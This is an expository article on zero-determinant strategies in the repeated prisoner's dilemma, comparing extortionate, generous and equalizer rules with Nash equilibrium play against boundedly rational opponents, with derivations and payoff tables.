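# Zero-determinant strategies against boundedly rational opponents, compared with Nash equilibrium play

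## The repeated prisoner's dilemma, Nash equilibrium and bounded rationality

Zero-determinant strategies are a family of simple rules for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a model of two parties who would both gain by cooperating but are each tempted to cheat. William Press and Freeman Dyson introduced these strategies in 2012. A player who uses one fixes a linear relation between her own long-run earnings and her opponent's, whatever he does. She can ensure, for example, that her earnings exceed a certain baseline by three times as much as his do.

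Most advice in game theory is based instead on the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each player does as well as possible given what the other is doing. Its appeal depends on both players being good at finding their best response. Zero-determinant strategies and Nash equilibrium lead to different play when the opponent is not good at this because he learns slowly, makes mistakes or acts from habit.

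### The game and its repetition

In a single prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each entry gives her payoff first, then his.

| | He cooperates | He defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| She defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists write T (temptation) for the lone defector's 5, R for the 3 each player earns from mutual cooperation, P for the 1 each earns from mutual defection, and S for the lone cooperator's 0. These values are conventional, and *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) gives the two conditions that any others must meet. The first, T > R > P > S, makes defection the better choice whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each. The second, 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5), means that they cannot beat steady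 cooperation by taking turns defecting, which would give each an average of 2.5 a round.

Players who meet repeatedly can reward cooperation and punish defection, but this stops working when they know which round is last. Defection in the last round cannot be punished later, so both players defect. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens, defection in the round before cannot be punished either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real people do not play this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, they behave much the same in long games of fixed length as in games of unknown length, except in the final few rounds. Theorists mostly study games with no known end. Because the total payoff in an endless game is infinite, they commonly compare players by average payoff per round, and a one-off gain or loss does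 not change the long-run average.

### Strategies and best replies

A strategy for the repeated game consists of a first move and a rule for choosing each later move from the history of play. Much of the theory needs only memory-one strategies, whose rule depends only on the previous round. Four probabilities describe such a rule: the chance that a player cooperates after both cooperated, after she alone cooperated, after she alone defected, and after both defected. Always defect is (0, 0, 0, 0). Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, is (1, 0, 1, 0). Grim trigger, which cooperates first but never cooperates again after any defection, is (1, 0, 0, 0).

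Press and Dyson proved that in an infinitely repeated game, a player gains no advantage from a longer memory against an opponent who remembers only the previous round. For any strategy the longer-memory player uses, some memory-one strategy would give both players the same average payoffs.

A player's best reply to an opponent's strategy is the strategy that earns the player the most against it. The table shows the average payoff of the row strategy against each column strategy.

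| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Grim trigger | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The largest number in each column is also the most that any strategy at all could earn there. Against tit-for-tat, for instance, every round in which he cheats her and collects 5 must eventually cost him a round at 0 before he can cheat her again, so cheating averages 2.5 at best and steady cooperation earns 3. (The same bookkeeping forces the two players' long-run averages to be equal, which makes tit-for-tat a zero-determinant strategy.)

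No row is best in every column. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and likewise found none that performed well in all the settings.

### Equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium and earn 1 each. Two tit-for-tat players or two grim-trigger players are also in equilibrium and earn 3 each. A player who always cooperates and a tit-for-tat player also earn 3 each, but they are not in equilibrium, because the tit-for-tat player could earn 5 by always defecting.

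Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out exactly which memory-one strategies can hold mutual cooperation in place. Take a strategy that starts by cooperating and continues as long as both cooperate, and write p₂, p₃ and p₄ for its chances of cooperating after she alone cooperated, after she alone defected and after both defected. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 it is a best reply to itself when

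⅔·p₃ ≤ 1 − p₂ and p₄ ≤ 1 − p₂,

and otherwise not (the one exception is the rule of repeating one's own last move for ever, which meets the inequalities and fails). The quantity 1 − p₂ is the chance that she punishes a defection, so the conditions say that punishment must be likely enough to outweigh her readiness to make peace afterwards. Grim trigger passes easily and tit-for-tat passes with room to spare. A softer tit-for-tat that lets a defection go with some probability still passes up to a probability of one third.

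There are many other equilibria. The folk theorem says roughly that sufficiently patient players can use the threat of punishment to sustain any feasible division of payoffs that gives each player more than the minimum the other could force on them. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) extended the theorem to players who value the future somewhat less than the present.

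Suppose that he always cooperates, she defects in every fourth round and cooperates in the rest, and any departure from this pattern brings permanent defection. She averages 3.5 and he averages 2.25, but he has no reason to depart because he would then average only 1. Equilibria vary widely even among memory-one strategies. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) summarises a classification by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin in which some equilibria lead to steady cooperation, some to steady defection and some to the players taking turns. She therefore learns little about what to do from knowing that he will play an equilibrium strategy.

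### What equilibrium play takes for granted

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) gives a clear reason for a player to choose her part of an equilibrium. A player is rational if she maximises her payoff given her beliefs. If both players are rational, know their own payoffs and know the strategy the other has chosen, then their choices form a Nash equilibrium, almost by definition. Aumann and Brandenburger also proved a subtler version for two players who know only each other's expectations. They showed that the players do not need common knowledge, the infinite chain of "he knows that she knows" that theorists had often thought necessary. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since two players can reach an equilibrium by luck. But the argument gives a player a reason to play an equilibrium only if she chooses a best reply to what she expects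 the other to do and that expectation is correct.

Aumann and Brandenburger call knowledge of what others will do "undoubtedly a strong assumption", but argue that it sometimes holds. For example, a car buyer may know the statistics on customers' bargaining that the salesman uses to form his expectations. The assumption is even stronger in a repeated game, because a strategy includes what a player would do in situations that never arise. A tit-for-tat player, a grim-trigger player and someone who always cooperates all behave identically as long as nobody defects. After a thousand rounds of mutual cooperation, a player still cannot tell which of them she is facing, so she does not know whether a single defection would go unpunished, bring one round of retaliation or end her opponent's cooperation permanently.

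A player's own actions can also keep him from discovering that his expectation is wrong. Suppose he is convinced that she will always defect, so he defects, which is the best reply. She is actually playing grim trigger, so she cooperates in round one and, after his defection, never cooperates again. From round two onwards he sees only defection, as he expected, and earns 1 a round when he could have earned 3, even though he correctly worked out his best reply to the strategy he expected.

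Finding the best reply to a strategy is itself difficult. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) and *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (2026) both point out that a reply has infinitely many alternatives, and that checking that none of them does better is hard in general. Against a strategy that remembers n rounds, it is enough to consider replies that also remember n rounds and never randomise. There are 16 of these for one round of memory, 65,536 for two and about 18 billion billion for three. If the opponent's strategy responds only to the player's moves and not to the opponent's own, the numbers fall to 4, 16 and 256. All these methods require knowing the opponent's strategy, which the player may not know.

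Players can also defect by accident. Two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium and earn 3 a round until one of them slips. That player gets 5 and the other gets 0, and from the next round both defect forever and earn 1 a round each. If each player slips on one move in a hundred, the first slip comes after about fifty rounds on average. Tit-for-tat does better but still suffers, because one slip sets off a long run of alternating defections. Two tit-for-tat players who slip at any constant rate below one half average 2.25 a round in the long run, the same as two players who toss coins.

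One can fairly object that grim trigger is just a badly chosen equilibrium strategy. Win-stay, lose-shift, the rule (1, 0, 0, 1), repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0. If one of two players using this rule slips, both defect in the next round and cooperate in the round after that, so the slip barely lowers their payoffs. The rule only just satisfies Akin's conditions at the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, because an opponent who always defects against it earns 5 and 1 in turn, an average of exactly 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. The player using the rule averages 0.5 against that opponent, half of what she would earn by always defecting. An equilibrium strategy that copes with accidents can therefore still serve her badly against an opponent who defects out of habit, since the equilibrium gives her a good result only if he plays his part in it.

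### Boundedly rational opponents

A boundedly rational opponent is a player who does not reliably find or play a best reply. Game theorists have tried to include such players in equilibrium theory, mostly for games with a known last round, where strictly rational players would defect throughout. They have assumed that players ignore very small gains, that players can follow only simple rules, or that one player thinks there is a small chance that the other is a tit-for-tat player. Each assumption makes cooperation possible until near the end. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes, each also leaves many equilibria with very little cooperation, and a player who wants to use the result must know which limitation the other has.

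Players can be limited in different ways. Some follow a fixed habit, such as always defecting or cooperating two times in three, regardless of what it earns them. Others learn step by step, trying small changes and keeping those that raise their payoff. Press and Dyson call such a player "evolutionary". He may be extremely good at raising his own score, but he does not consider his opponent's score or the possibility that she has a strategy and might change it in response to his. Separately, a player with an excellent strategy can still make mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button or misreading what the other player did.

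Imitators copy whoever seems to be doing well, which can change their goal. Akin points out that a player who cares only about her own payoff would accept a change that gave her one more point and her partner two, but that selection works against this change in an evolutionary setting, where success means doing better than one's competitors.

Concern for fairness is not a form of bounded rationality, although it can lead to the same behavior. The payoffs in the model stand for everything a player cares about, and Akin notes that if cheating a cooperator makes a player feel guilty, his payoff from doing so is lower than the one in the table. Guilt worth 3 points reduces the payoff of 5 to 2, which is less than the 3 he gets for cooperating, so cooperating with a cooperator becomes his best move even in a single round. Likewise, someone who turns down a profitable but lopsided arrangement in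 an experiment for money may be competently pursuing what he wants. The difference matters because more experience may teach a slow learner to accept such arrangements, but there is no reason to expect it to change the behavior of someone who refuses on principle.

A player seldom knows which of these kinds of opponent she faces. As Shulman (2012) notes in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, always defecting guarantees her an average payoff of at least 1 against any opponent, but she misses the average of 3 she could have earned with a partner willing to cooperate.

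## How a zero-determinant strategy fixes a payoff relation

A zero-determinant strategy guarantees a fixed relation between a player's payoff and her opponent's, whereas always defecting guarantees her a minimum payoff. Under Press and Dyson's example rule, (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), her average payoff exceeds 1 by three times as much as his does.

Akin points out that Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund had already described equalizers, the strategies that set an opponent's payoff to a chosen number, in 1997. Press and Dyson wrote that they knew of no earlier recognition of zero-determinant strategies. The extortionate strategies were new in 2012, and so was the algebra that produces both kinds at once. Akin remembers being surprised by the result, because so much work had already been done on memory-one strategies.

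### The determinant in the name

When both players use memory-one strategies, the outcome of each round determines the probability of each outcome in the next. Over a long game, each of the four outcomes usually settles to a steady share of the rounds. Press and Dyson wrote each player's average payoff as a ratio of two determinants. A determinant is a single number computed from a square table of numbers, here four by four, and it equals zero whenever one column is a multiple of another.

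One column of their table holds the numbers (p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄), which depend only on her strategy, and another column depends only on his. The last column holds the payoffs for the four outcomes, or any combination of payoffs whose average we want, such as her payoff minus three times his plus 2. If she picks her four probabilities so that her column is a multiple of the last one, the determinant in the numerator is zero, so the combination averages zero whatever his strategy.

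This derivation assumes that the opponent also remembers one round. Press and Dyson added separate arguments for opponents who remember more or who keep changing strategy. A shorter proof covers all these cases.

### Why the relation holds

Later authors call the core of the shorter proof Akin's lemma, although Akin credits it to Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund. It tracks her chance of cooperating from round to round.

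1. Take any round n. Write v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ for the chances that both cooperate, that she alone cooperates, that she alone defects and that both defect. Her chance of cooperating in round n is v₁ + v₂.

2. In round n + 1 she follows her rule, so her chance of cooperating is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄. Subtract the chance from step 1, and the change from one round to the next is (p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄. This is the expected value, over the outcome of round n, of the four numbers (p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄).

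3. Add up these changes over N rounds. Everything in between cancels, as it does when one adds up the daily changes in a bank account, and only her last chance of cooperating minus her first remains. Both are probabilities, so the total lies between −1 and 1. Divided by N, it shrinks to zero as the game goes on. The four numbers therefore average zero over a long game.

4. Suppose that she has chosen her rule so that the four numbers are proportional to some combination of the payoffs, a·(her payoff) + b·(his payoff) + c, worked out for each outcome. Then that combination averages zero as well, which means that a·(her average) + b·(his average) + c = 0.

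His strategy appears only in the chances v₁ to v₄, and the argument holds for any values they take. He may remember the whole game, change his plan every round or be replaced by another player. He could even see her move before choosing his own. His goals and beliefs don't matter either, whereas Aumann and Brandenburger's case for equilibrium play assumed that both players are rational and know each other's strategies.

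The result assumes only that she keeps to her rule. To do so, she has to see his moves correctly, make the moves she intends, and randomize afresh each round so that he cannot predict the draw and act on it. The relation she fixes is between the payoffs in the table, so it need not hold for his real payoffs if guilt or anything else makes them different.

The rule (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) illustrates step 4. Suppose she keeps a running balance, adding her gain above 1 each round and subtracting three times his.

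| Last outcome | Payoffs (hers, his) | Change in the balance | Divided by 26 | Her chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 | −4/26 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| She alone cooperated | 0, 5 | −1 − 12 = −13 | −13/26 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| She alone defected | 5, 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

When she cooperates, the balance falls by 4 if he cooperates and by 13 if he defects. When she defects, it rises by 7 if he cooperates and doesn't change if he defects. After each round, she switches moves with a probability proportional to how much that round changed the balance. She switches to defection half the time after a fall of 13 and about one time in seven after a fall of 4.

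The lemma holds for every memory-one rule, but it usually doesn't fix any combination of payoffs. For win-stay, lose-shift, the rule (1, 0, 0, 1), the four numbers are (0, −1, 0, 1), so the lemma implies that he cheats her exactly as often as they both defect. This holds against any opponent, but he can still move the pair of average payoffs around a polygon. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) illustrates this with randomly chosen opponents. If she uses a zero-determinant rule instead, he can only move the pair along a line.

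Chen, Wang and Fu (2022), in *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies*, give a test that separates the two cases. At the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 it comes to

p₄ = 1 − 3p₁ + 2p₂ + 2p₃.

Tit-for-tat passes because 1 − 3 + 0 + 2 is 0, which equals its p₄, but win-stay, lose-shift fails because the right-hand side is −2 and its p₄ is 1. A rule picked at random practically never passes, so a player has to choose a zero-determinant strategy deliberately. The only rule that passes without fixing a payoff relation is (1, 1, 0, 0), which always repeats the player's own last move. Its values of p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃ and p₄ are all zero, so the relation reduces to 0 = 0 and doesn't constrain either player's payoff.

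### How far the payoffs can stray from the relation

Step 3 of the proof limits totals as well as long-run averages, because the sum of the changes stays between −1 and 1 however many rounds the players complete. Ueda (2026) generalized this in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, proving that the expected total of whatever combination a zero-determinant player controls stays within a bound that does not grow with the length of the game.

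With the rule in the table, the bound is 26 points. Her expected total gain and three times his expected total gain never differ by more than that, which is a lot in a short game and next to nothing in a very long one. (These are expected values. In any single match luck adds a deviation of its own.)

Ueda checked the theorem on an equalizer that aims to hold the opponent's average at 2. The rule is (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3), and after any number of rounds the opponent's expected total should lie within 3 points of twice that number. Ueda simulated a million games against an opponent who moved at random after the first round, and the totals stayed within this bound.

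The theorem also drops the assumption, made in earlier proofs, that the long-run averages exist. An opponent can play so that they don't. In Ueda's example, a player facing tit-for-tat alternates between stretches of cooperation and stretches of defection, each three times as long as the one before. Both players' averages then swing forever between about 2.5 and about 1.5, so neither player has a long-run average payoff. The bound still applies, so the two players' expected totals are never more than 5 points apart.

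Her first move determines whom any discrepancy from the relation favors. If she defects in round one, her chance of cooperating starts at 0 and can never be lower, so the expected balance is never negative and she gets at least three times his gain at every stage of the game. If she cooperates in round one, the expected balance is never positive, so any discrepancy favors him.

She can also tighten the bound by reacting more strongly. Dividing the changes in the balance by 13 instead of 26 gives the rule (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0), which fixes the same relation with a bound of 13 points. A divisor smaller than 13 would make the second probability negative. Press and Dyson caution that at such extreme settings two players are more likely to get stuck in an endless duel, like two tit-for-tat players who retaliate in turn after one slip.

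### Extortionate, generous and equalizer strategies

Chen and colleagues put all these strategies into one formula with three adjustable numbers. The first is a baseline payoff, written O, and the second is the factor χ. Together they define the relation:

her payoff − O = χ · (his payoff − O).

Hilbe and colleagues observe that the baseline is what the strategy earns against a copy of itself. The third number, φ, sets how strongly the strategy reacts. It does not appear in the payoff relation, but the bound on the balance is 1/φ.

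| Last outcome | Her chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 − φ(χ − 1)(R − O) |
| She alone cooperated | 1 − φ[χ(T − O) + (O − S)] |
| She alone defected | φ[χ(O − S) + (T − O)] |
| Both defected | φ(χ − 1)(O − P) |

She can enforce any payoff relation for which all four entries are probabilities. With χ above 1, a baseline O higher than R would make the first entry larger than 1, and one lower than P would make the last entry negative, so O must lie between P and R. The factor χ can be as large as she likes, provided that φ is small enough that both expressions in square brackets are at most 1 when multiplied by φ. Chen and colleagues also describe rules with a negative χ, under which she loses whenever he gains.

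Setting the baseline at the low end of its range gives the extortionate strategies, and setting it at the high end gives the generous ones. Letting χ grow without limit gives the equalizers, because his payoff must then equal the baseline for hers to stay finite. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, these strategies are as follows.

| Family | Relation | Rule | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate (O = 1) | hers − 1 = χ(his − 1) | (1 − 2φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(4χ + 1), φ(χ + 4), 0) | χ > 1, φ up to 1/(4χ + 1) |
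| Generous (O = 3) | 3 − hers = χ(3 − his) | (1, 1 − φ(2χ + 3), φ(3χ + 2), 2φ(χ − 1)) | χ > 1, φ up to 1/(3χ + 2) |
| Equalizer | his = r | (1 − (3 − r)/W, 1 − (5 − r)/W, r/W, (r − 1)/W) | r from 1 to 3, W at least the larger of r and 5 − r |

An extortioner never cooperates after both have defected. If she did, she would risk getting 0 while he got 5, and she could not keep her gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 at χ times his. With χ = 1, the extortion formula gives equal payoffs, and tit-for-tat is the case φ = 1/5. Against an opponent who always cooperates, she averages (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) and he averages (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ). With χ = 5, these averages are 3.94 and 1.59. χ has no upper limit, and as it increases, her payoff approaches 4.33 and his falls toward 1, the payoff from mutual defection.

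Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin introduced generous strategies as a counterpart to extortion. Hilbe and colleagues call the users of these strategies compliers. A complier always cooperates after mutual cooperation, and when the payoffs fall below 3, she takes the larger shortfall, χ times her opponent's. She also sometimes cooperates after both have defected, which an extortioner never does.

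With an equalizer, she fixes his payoff at r and leaves her own free. Press and Dyson's formula gives r as an average of P and R, with weights 1 − p₁ and p₄. The more often she defects after mutual cooperation, the closer his payoff is to P = 1, and the more often she cooperates after mutual defection, the closer it is to R = 3. No rule could fix his payoff outside that range, because he can get at least 1 by always defecting and can never average more than 3 by always cooperating.

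### The rules at work against four opponents

The fixed relation can look like a trick until one follows the extortionate rule (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) through actual play.

Against an opponent who always cooperates, the zero-determinant player defects with probability 2/13, or 4/26, after a round of mutual cooperation. After a round in which she defected, she cooperates with probability 7/26. In the long run she therefore defects in 4 of every 11 rounds. Her average payoff is (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73, and her opponent's is (7 × 3)/11, or about 1.91.

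Against an opponent who always defects, she soon defects too, and from then on p₄ = 0 keeps her there. Both average 1.

Suppose the opponent tosses a coin every round to decide whether to cooperate. If the zero-determinant player cooperated last time, she cooperates again with probability 35/52, the average of 11/13 and 1/2. If she defected last time, she cooperates with probability 7/52, the average of 7/26 and 0. In the long run she therefore cooperates in 7 rounds out of 24, and the average payoffs per round are 2.56 for her and 1.52 for him.

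None of these opponents responds to her moves, so the last row of the next table adds a win-stay, lose-shift player, who does. The other columns show an equalizer with a target of 2, which uses the rule (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3), and a generous strategy with χ = 3, which uses the rule (1, 13/22, 1/2, 2/11). Her payoff comes first.

| Opponent | Extortionate, χ = 3 | Equalizer, r = 2 | Generous, χ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
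| Always cooperates | 3.73, 1.91 | 3.67, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Always defects | 1, 1 | 0.75, 2 | 0.69, 2.23 |
| Tosses a coin | 2.56, 1.52 | 2.36, 2 | 2.06, 2.69 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.36, 1.45 | 2.45, 2 | 3, 3 |

In the extortionate column, her gains above 1 are 2.73, 0, 1.56 and 1.36, and his are 0.91, 0, 0.52 and 0.45. Apart from rounding, each of her gains is three times his. In the generous column, her shortfalls below 3 are likewise three times his. Against the coin-tosser, for instance, she falls short by 0.94 and he by 0.31.

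The payoff level varies down each column. With the extortionate rule, he decides whether she earns 3.73 or 1, and she can do nothing about it without changing her rule. But both payoffs rise and fall together along the line, so he cannot raise his own without raising hers three times as much. With the equalizer, he gets 2 whatever he does, so he has no payoff reason to prefer that she earn 3.67 rather than 0.75.

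If both players use zero-determinant strategies, both relations hold, so the payoffs lie where the two lines cross. Tit-for-tat makes the payoffs equal, and the extortionate rule makes her gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 three times his. Both conditions hold only if each player earns 1.

### What he cannot escape and what she cannot fix

A long memory does not help the opponent get off the line, because the proof does not depend on his memory. Nor can it take him to a point on the line that a short memory could not reach, because the zero-determinant player reacts only to the last outcome. Suppose he consults the last thousand rounds before every move. Over the whole game, he will still have cooperated with some definite frequency after each of the four outcomes, and an opponent who remembered only the last outcome and cooperated at random with those frequencies would have produced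 the same average payoffs. To her, as Press and Dyson put it, his records amount to "a peculiar kind of random number generator". The same reasoning applies to an opponent who changes his strategy on every move to keep the game from settling down. His changes average out to one fixed strategy, and her relation holds against every fixed strategy.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a zero-determinant player can set her opponent's payoff but not her own. If he always defects, she can never average more than 1, and if he always cooperates, she can never average less than 3, so no strategy can give her the same payoff in both cases. Press and Dyson tried to build a rule for setting one's own payoff and found that the only one with valid probabilities was (1, 1, 0, 0), which only repeats the player's last move.

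She can fix his average payoff but not her own because of how the payoff table is laid out. He gets 3 or 5 when she cooperates and 0 or 1 when she defects. So for any target from 1 to 3, her cooperation never gives him less than the target and her defection never gives him more. Her own payoffs are 3 or 0 when she cooperates and 5 or 1 when she defects. These ranges overlap, so neither move reliably pushes her average up or down.

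### Which games allow such strategies

Ueda (2022), in *Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of Zero-Determinant Strategies*, proved that a player has a zero-determinant strategy if and only if some combination of the payoffs is never negative when she makes one move and never positive when she makes another, whatever the other players do. The combination must be nonzero for at least one outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent's payoff minus 2 meets this condition because it is 1 or 3 when she cooperates and −2 or −1 when she defects.

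Rock-paper-scissors has no zero-determinant strategy. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The opponent's payoff is always the negative of the player's, so any linear combination of their payoffs and a constant reduces to k times her payoff plus a constant c. To enforce a payoff relation, she needs one move that keeps this sum from falling below zero whatever he plays, and another that keeps it from rising above zero. Each of her moves can win, lose or draw, so the first condition requires c ≥ |k| and the second requires c ≤ −|k|. Both hold only when k = c = 0, which leaves no relation to enforce.

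Ueda also proved that every symmetric two-player game without a cycle like this one, a group of moves in which every move loses to another in the group, has a zero-determinant strategy. Without such a cycle, a player can even force equal payoffs, as tit-for-tat does in the prisoner's dilemma. Some games with a cycle also have zero-determinant strategies. For example, rock-paper-scissors with two added moves that always pay both players 0 meets the condition, even though rock, paper and scissors still form a cycle. Researchers have also built zero-determinant strategies for games with many players or many moves, including public goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a common pot.

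A player can sometimes fix her own payoff even when Ueda's condition fails. Someone who picks rock, paper or scissors at random with equal chances averages 0 against any opponent, without using a zero-determinant strategy. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) gives a similar example with two moves. One gives her −1 or −2, depending on the opponent's move, and the other gives her 1 or 2 respectively, so choosing between them by coin toss gives her an average of exactly 0. The result that a player cannot set her own payoff therefore applies to the prisoner's dilemma and games like it, but not to all games.

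### What a longer memory adds for her

A zero-determinant player can control more in one respect by remembering several rounds instead of one. *Controlling conditional expectations by zero-determinant strategies* (Ueda, 2020) constructs rules with longer memories that fix a relation between the players' payoffs in selected rounds only, such as those that follow a particular run of outcomes. She can choose which rounds to count, for example only those that went badly for one player. Related rules reduce the long-run frequency of a chosen pattern of outcomes to zero. Grim trigger is a simple case that needs one round of memory. Its four numbers are (0, −1, 0, 0), so by Akin's lemma the share of rounds in which her opponent cheats her must be zero in the long run. Those are the only rounds in which she earns less than he does, so he cannot earn more than she does over a long game.

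If she wants to enforce a relation between the players' overall payoffs, extra memory doesn't help her. Dimou and McAvoy proved that if any strategy, however complicated, can enforce such a relation, a very simple one can too. The simple strategy mixes two fixed ways of playing, one that never lets the controlled combination fall below zero on average and one that never lets it rise above zero on average. After each round she adjusts the mixture, using only his last move and the probabilities she has just played with. This differs slightly from a memory-one rule, which uses the move she actually made. Although her last probability is a single number, it can depend on all his past moves.

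Their theorem covers games that continue after each round with a fixed probability, and it gives the smallest probability at which a player can enforce the relation. For extortion with a factor of 3 and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this minimum is 9/13. She can therefore enforce the relation exactly in expected payoffs if the game lasts at least 3.25 rounds on average and she defects in the first round. By contrast, Dimou and McAvoy show that no strategy, including tit-for-tat, can enforce exactly equal payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma that might end.

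Dimou and McAvoy also found that a computer can use linear programming, a standard method, to determine quickly whether a given relation is enforceable and, if it is, to build a strategy that enforces it. It needs only the payoff table and the chance of another round, not the opponent's strategy.

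## How payoff guarantees differ from Nash equilibrium

A player can work out a zero-determinant strategy from the payoff table alone, without knowing who her opponent is. Calling such a strategy robust could mean at least four things: that she fixes a relation between the two payoffs, that she never earns less than her opponent, that she is guaranteed some minimum payoff, or that she earns a lot against the opponents she is likely to meet. Every zero-determinant strategy fixes a relation, but some let the opponent earn more, and none guarantees a higher minimum than always defecting does.

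A Nash equilibrium is a property of a pair of strategies, and it guarantees neither player anything if the other deviates. Win-stay, lose-shift forms an equilibrium with itself at the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, but its user does not fix a relation between the two players' payoffs and can end up far behind her opponent. An extortioner does fix such a relation, never falls behind at those payoffs and has a guaranteed minimum payoff, but her strategy is rarely part of an equilibrium.

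### Never earning less than the opponent

An extortioner enforces the relation hers − P = χ(his − P). Subtracting his − P from both sides gives

hers − his = (χ − 1)(his − P),

so she is ahead whenever he earns more than P. She can fall behind only if he earns less than P, and in that case she earns even less than he does. This cannot happen if T + S is at least 2P. The two payoffs in any round add up to 2R, T + S or 2P, and none of these is then smaller than 2P, so the two averages cannot both be below P. With the usual payoffs T + S is 5 and 2P is 2, and she never trails.

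Some prisoner's dilemmas do not meet this condition. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, studied one with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −3. When one player cheats the other in this game, their payoffs total −1, which is worse than the 0 they get if both defect. Suppose an extortioner plays it against win-stay, lose-shift. After a round of mutual defection he cooperates and she defects, so she cheats him. He then switches to defection, and she sometimes cooperates in that round, so he cheats her. They never both cooperate. With χ = 2 she averages −0.45 and he averages −0.23. Her relation still holds, but now it means she loses twice as much as he does. If she raises χ to 3, her average falls to −0.52 and his rises to −0.17. By always defecting she would have averaged 1 against him, and at least 0 against anyone.

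A player can avoid trailing without fixing a payoff relation. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, worked out which memory-one strategies never trail in a game that may end after any round. The player must defect in the first round and never cooperate after both have defected. Her chance of cooperating is p₂ after only he defected and p₃ after only she did, and p₂ + p₃ multiplied by the chance of another round must not exceed 1. Always defect and a grim trigger that opens with defection pass easily, because p₂ + p₃ is 0 for both. For an extortionate strategy, the sum is 1 − φ(χ − 1)(T + S − 2P), which is at most 1 if T + S is at least 2P, so this derivation leads to the same condition.

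Other zero-determinant players can earn less than their opponents. With a general baseline O, the relation is hers − his = (χ − 1)(his − O), so she leads only against opponents who earn more than O. Chen and Fu drew opponents at random from all memory-one strategies and found that she outearned fewer of them as she raised her baseline, although at the usual payoffs she still outearned most of them with a baseline halfway between P and R. With the highest baseline, R = 3, she is a generous player and can never lead, because an opponent who earned more than 3 would make her earn more than 3 as well, and their combined payoff cannot average more than 6 per round.

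An equalizer can earn much less than its opponent. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) describe an equalizer that sets its opponent's payoff to 2. Against an opponent who always defects, the equalizer earns less than half that amount.

### Securing a minimum

Roemheld (2013), in *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief*, defines the maximin payoff as the highest payoff a player can guarantee herself whatever her opponent does. In the prisoner's dilemma this is P, here equal to 1. She can guarantee 1 by always defecting, and her opponent can hold her to at most 1 by always defecting, so no strategy can guarantee her more.

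When T + S is at least 2P, an extortioner secures the highest payoff a player can guarantee, but so does a player who always defects. Extortion therefore gives no extra protection against the worst case. Unlike constant defection, it gives the opponent an incentive to cooperate.

Other families give up some of the guaranteed minimum. Their worst case is an opponent who always defects, and their guarantees follow from the line of average payoffs possible against such an opponent. A player who uses an equalizer to set her opponent's average payoff at r is sure of only (5 − r)/4, which is 1 if r = 1 and 0.5 if r = 3. A generous player is sure of (3 + 2χ)/(1 + 4χ), which is 0.69 at χ = 3 and falls toward 0.5 as χ increases.

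Maximin reasoning and zero-determinant play have in common that neither needs any belief about the opponent, whereas choosing a best reply does.

### Four strategies against two opponents

These guarantees don't determine how much she will earn. The next table compares four strategies against a coin-tosser, who cooperates half the time and ignores her moves, and against an opponent who finds his best reply. Strong generosity is the generous rule with χ = 3 that reacts as sharply as possible, (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11).

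| Her strategy | Never trails | Guaranteed minimum | Against a coin-tosser | Against a best replier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Extortion, χ = 3 | Yes | 1 | 2.56 | 3.73 |
| Tit-for-tat | Yes | 1 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Strong generosity | No | 0.69 | 2.06 | 3 |

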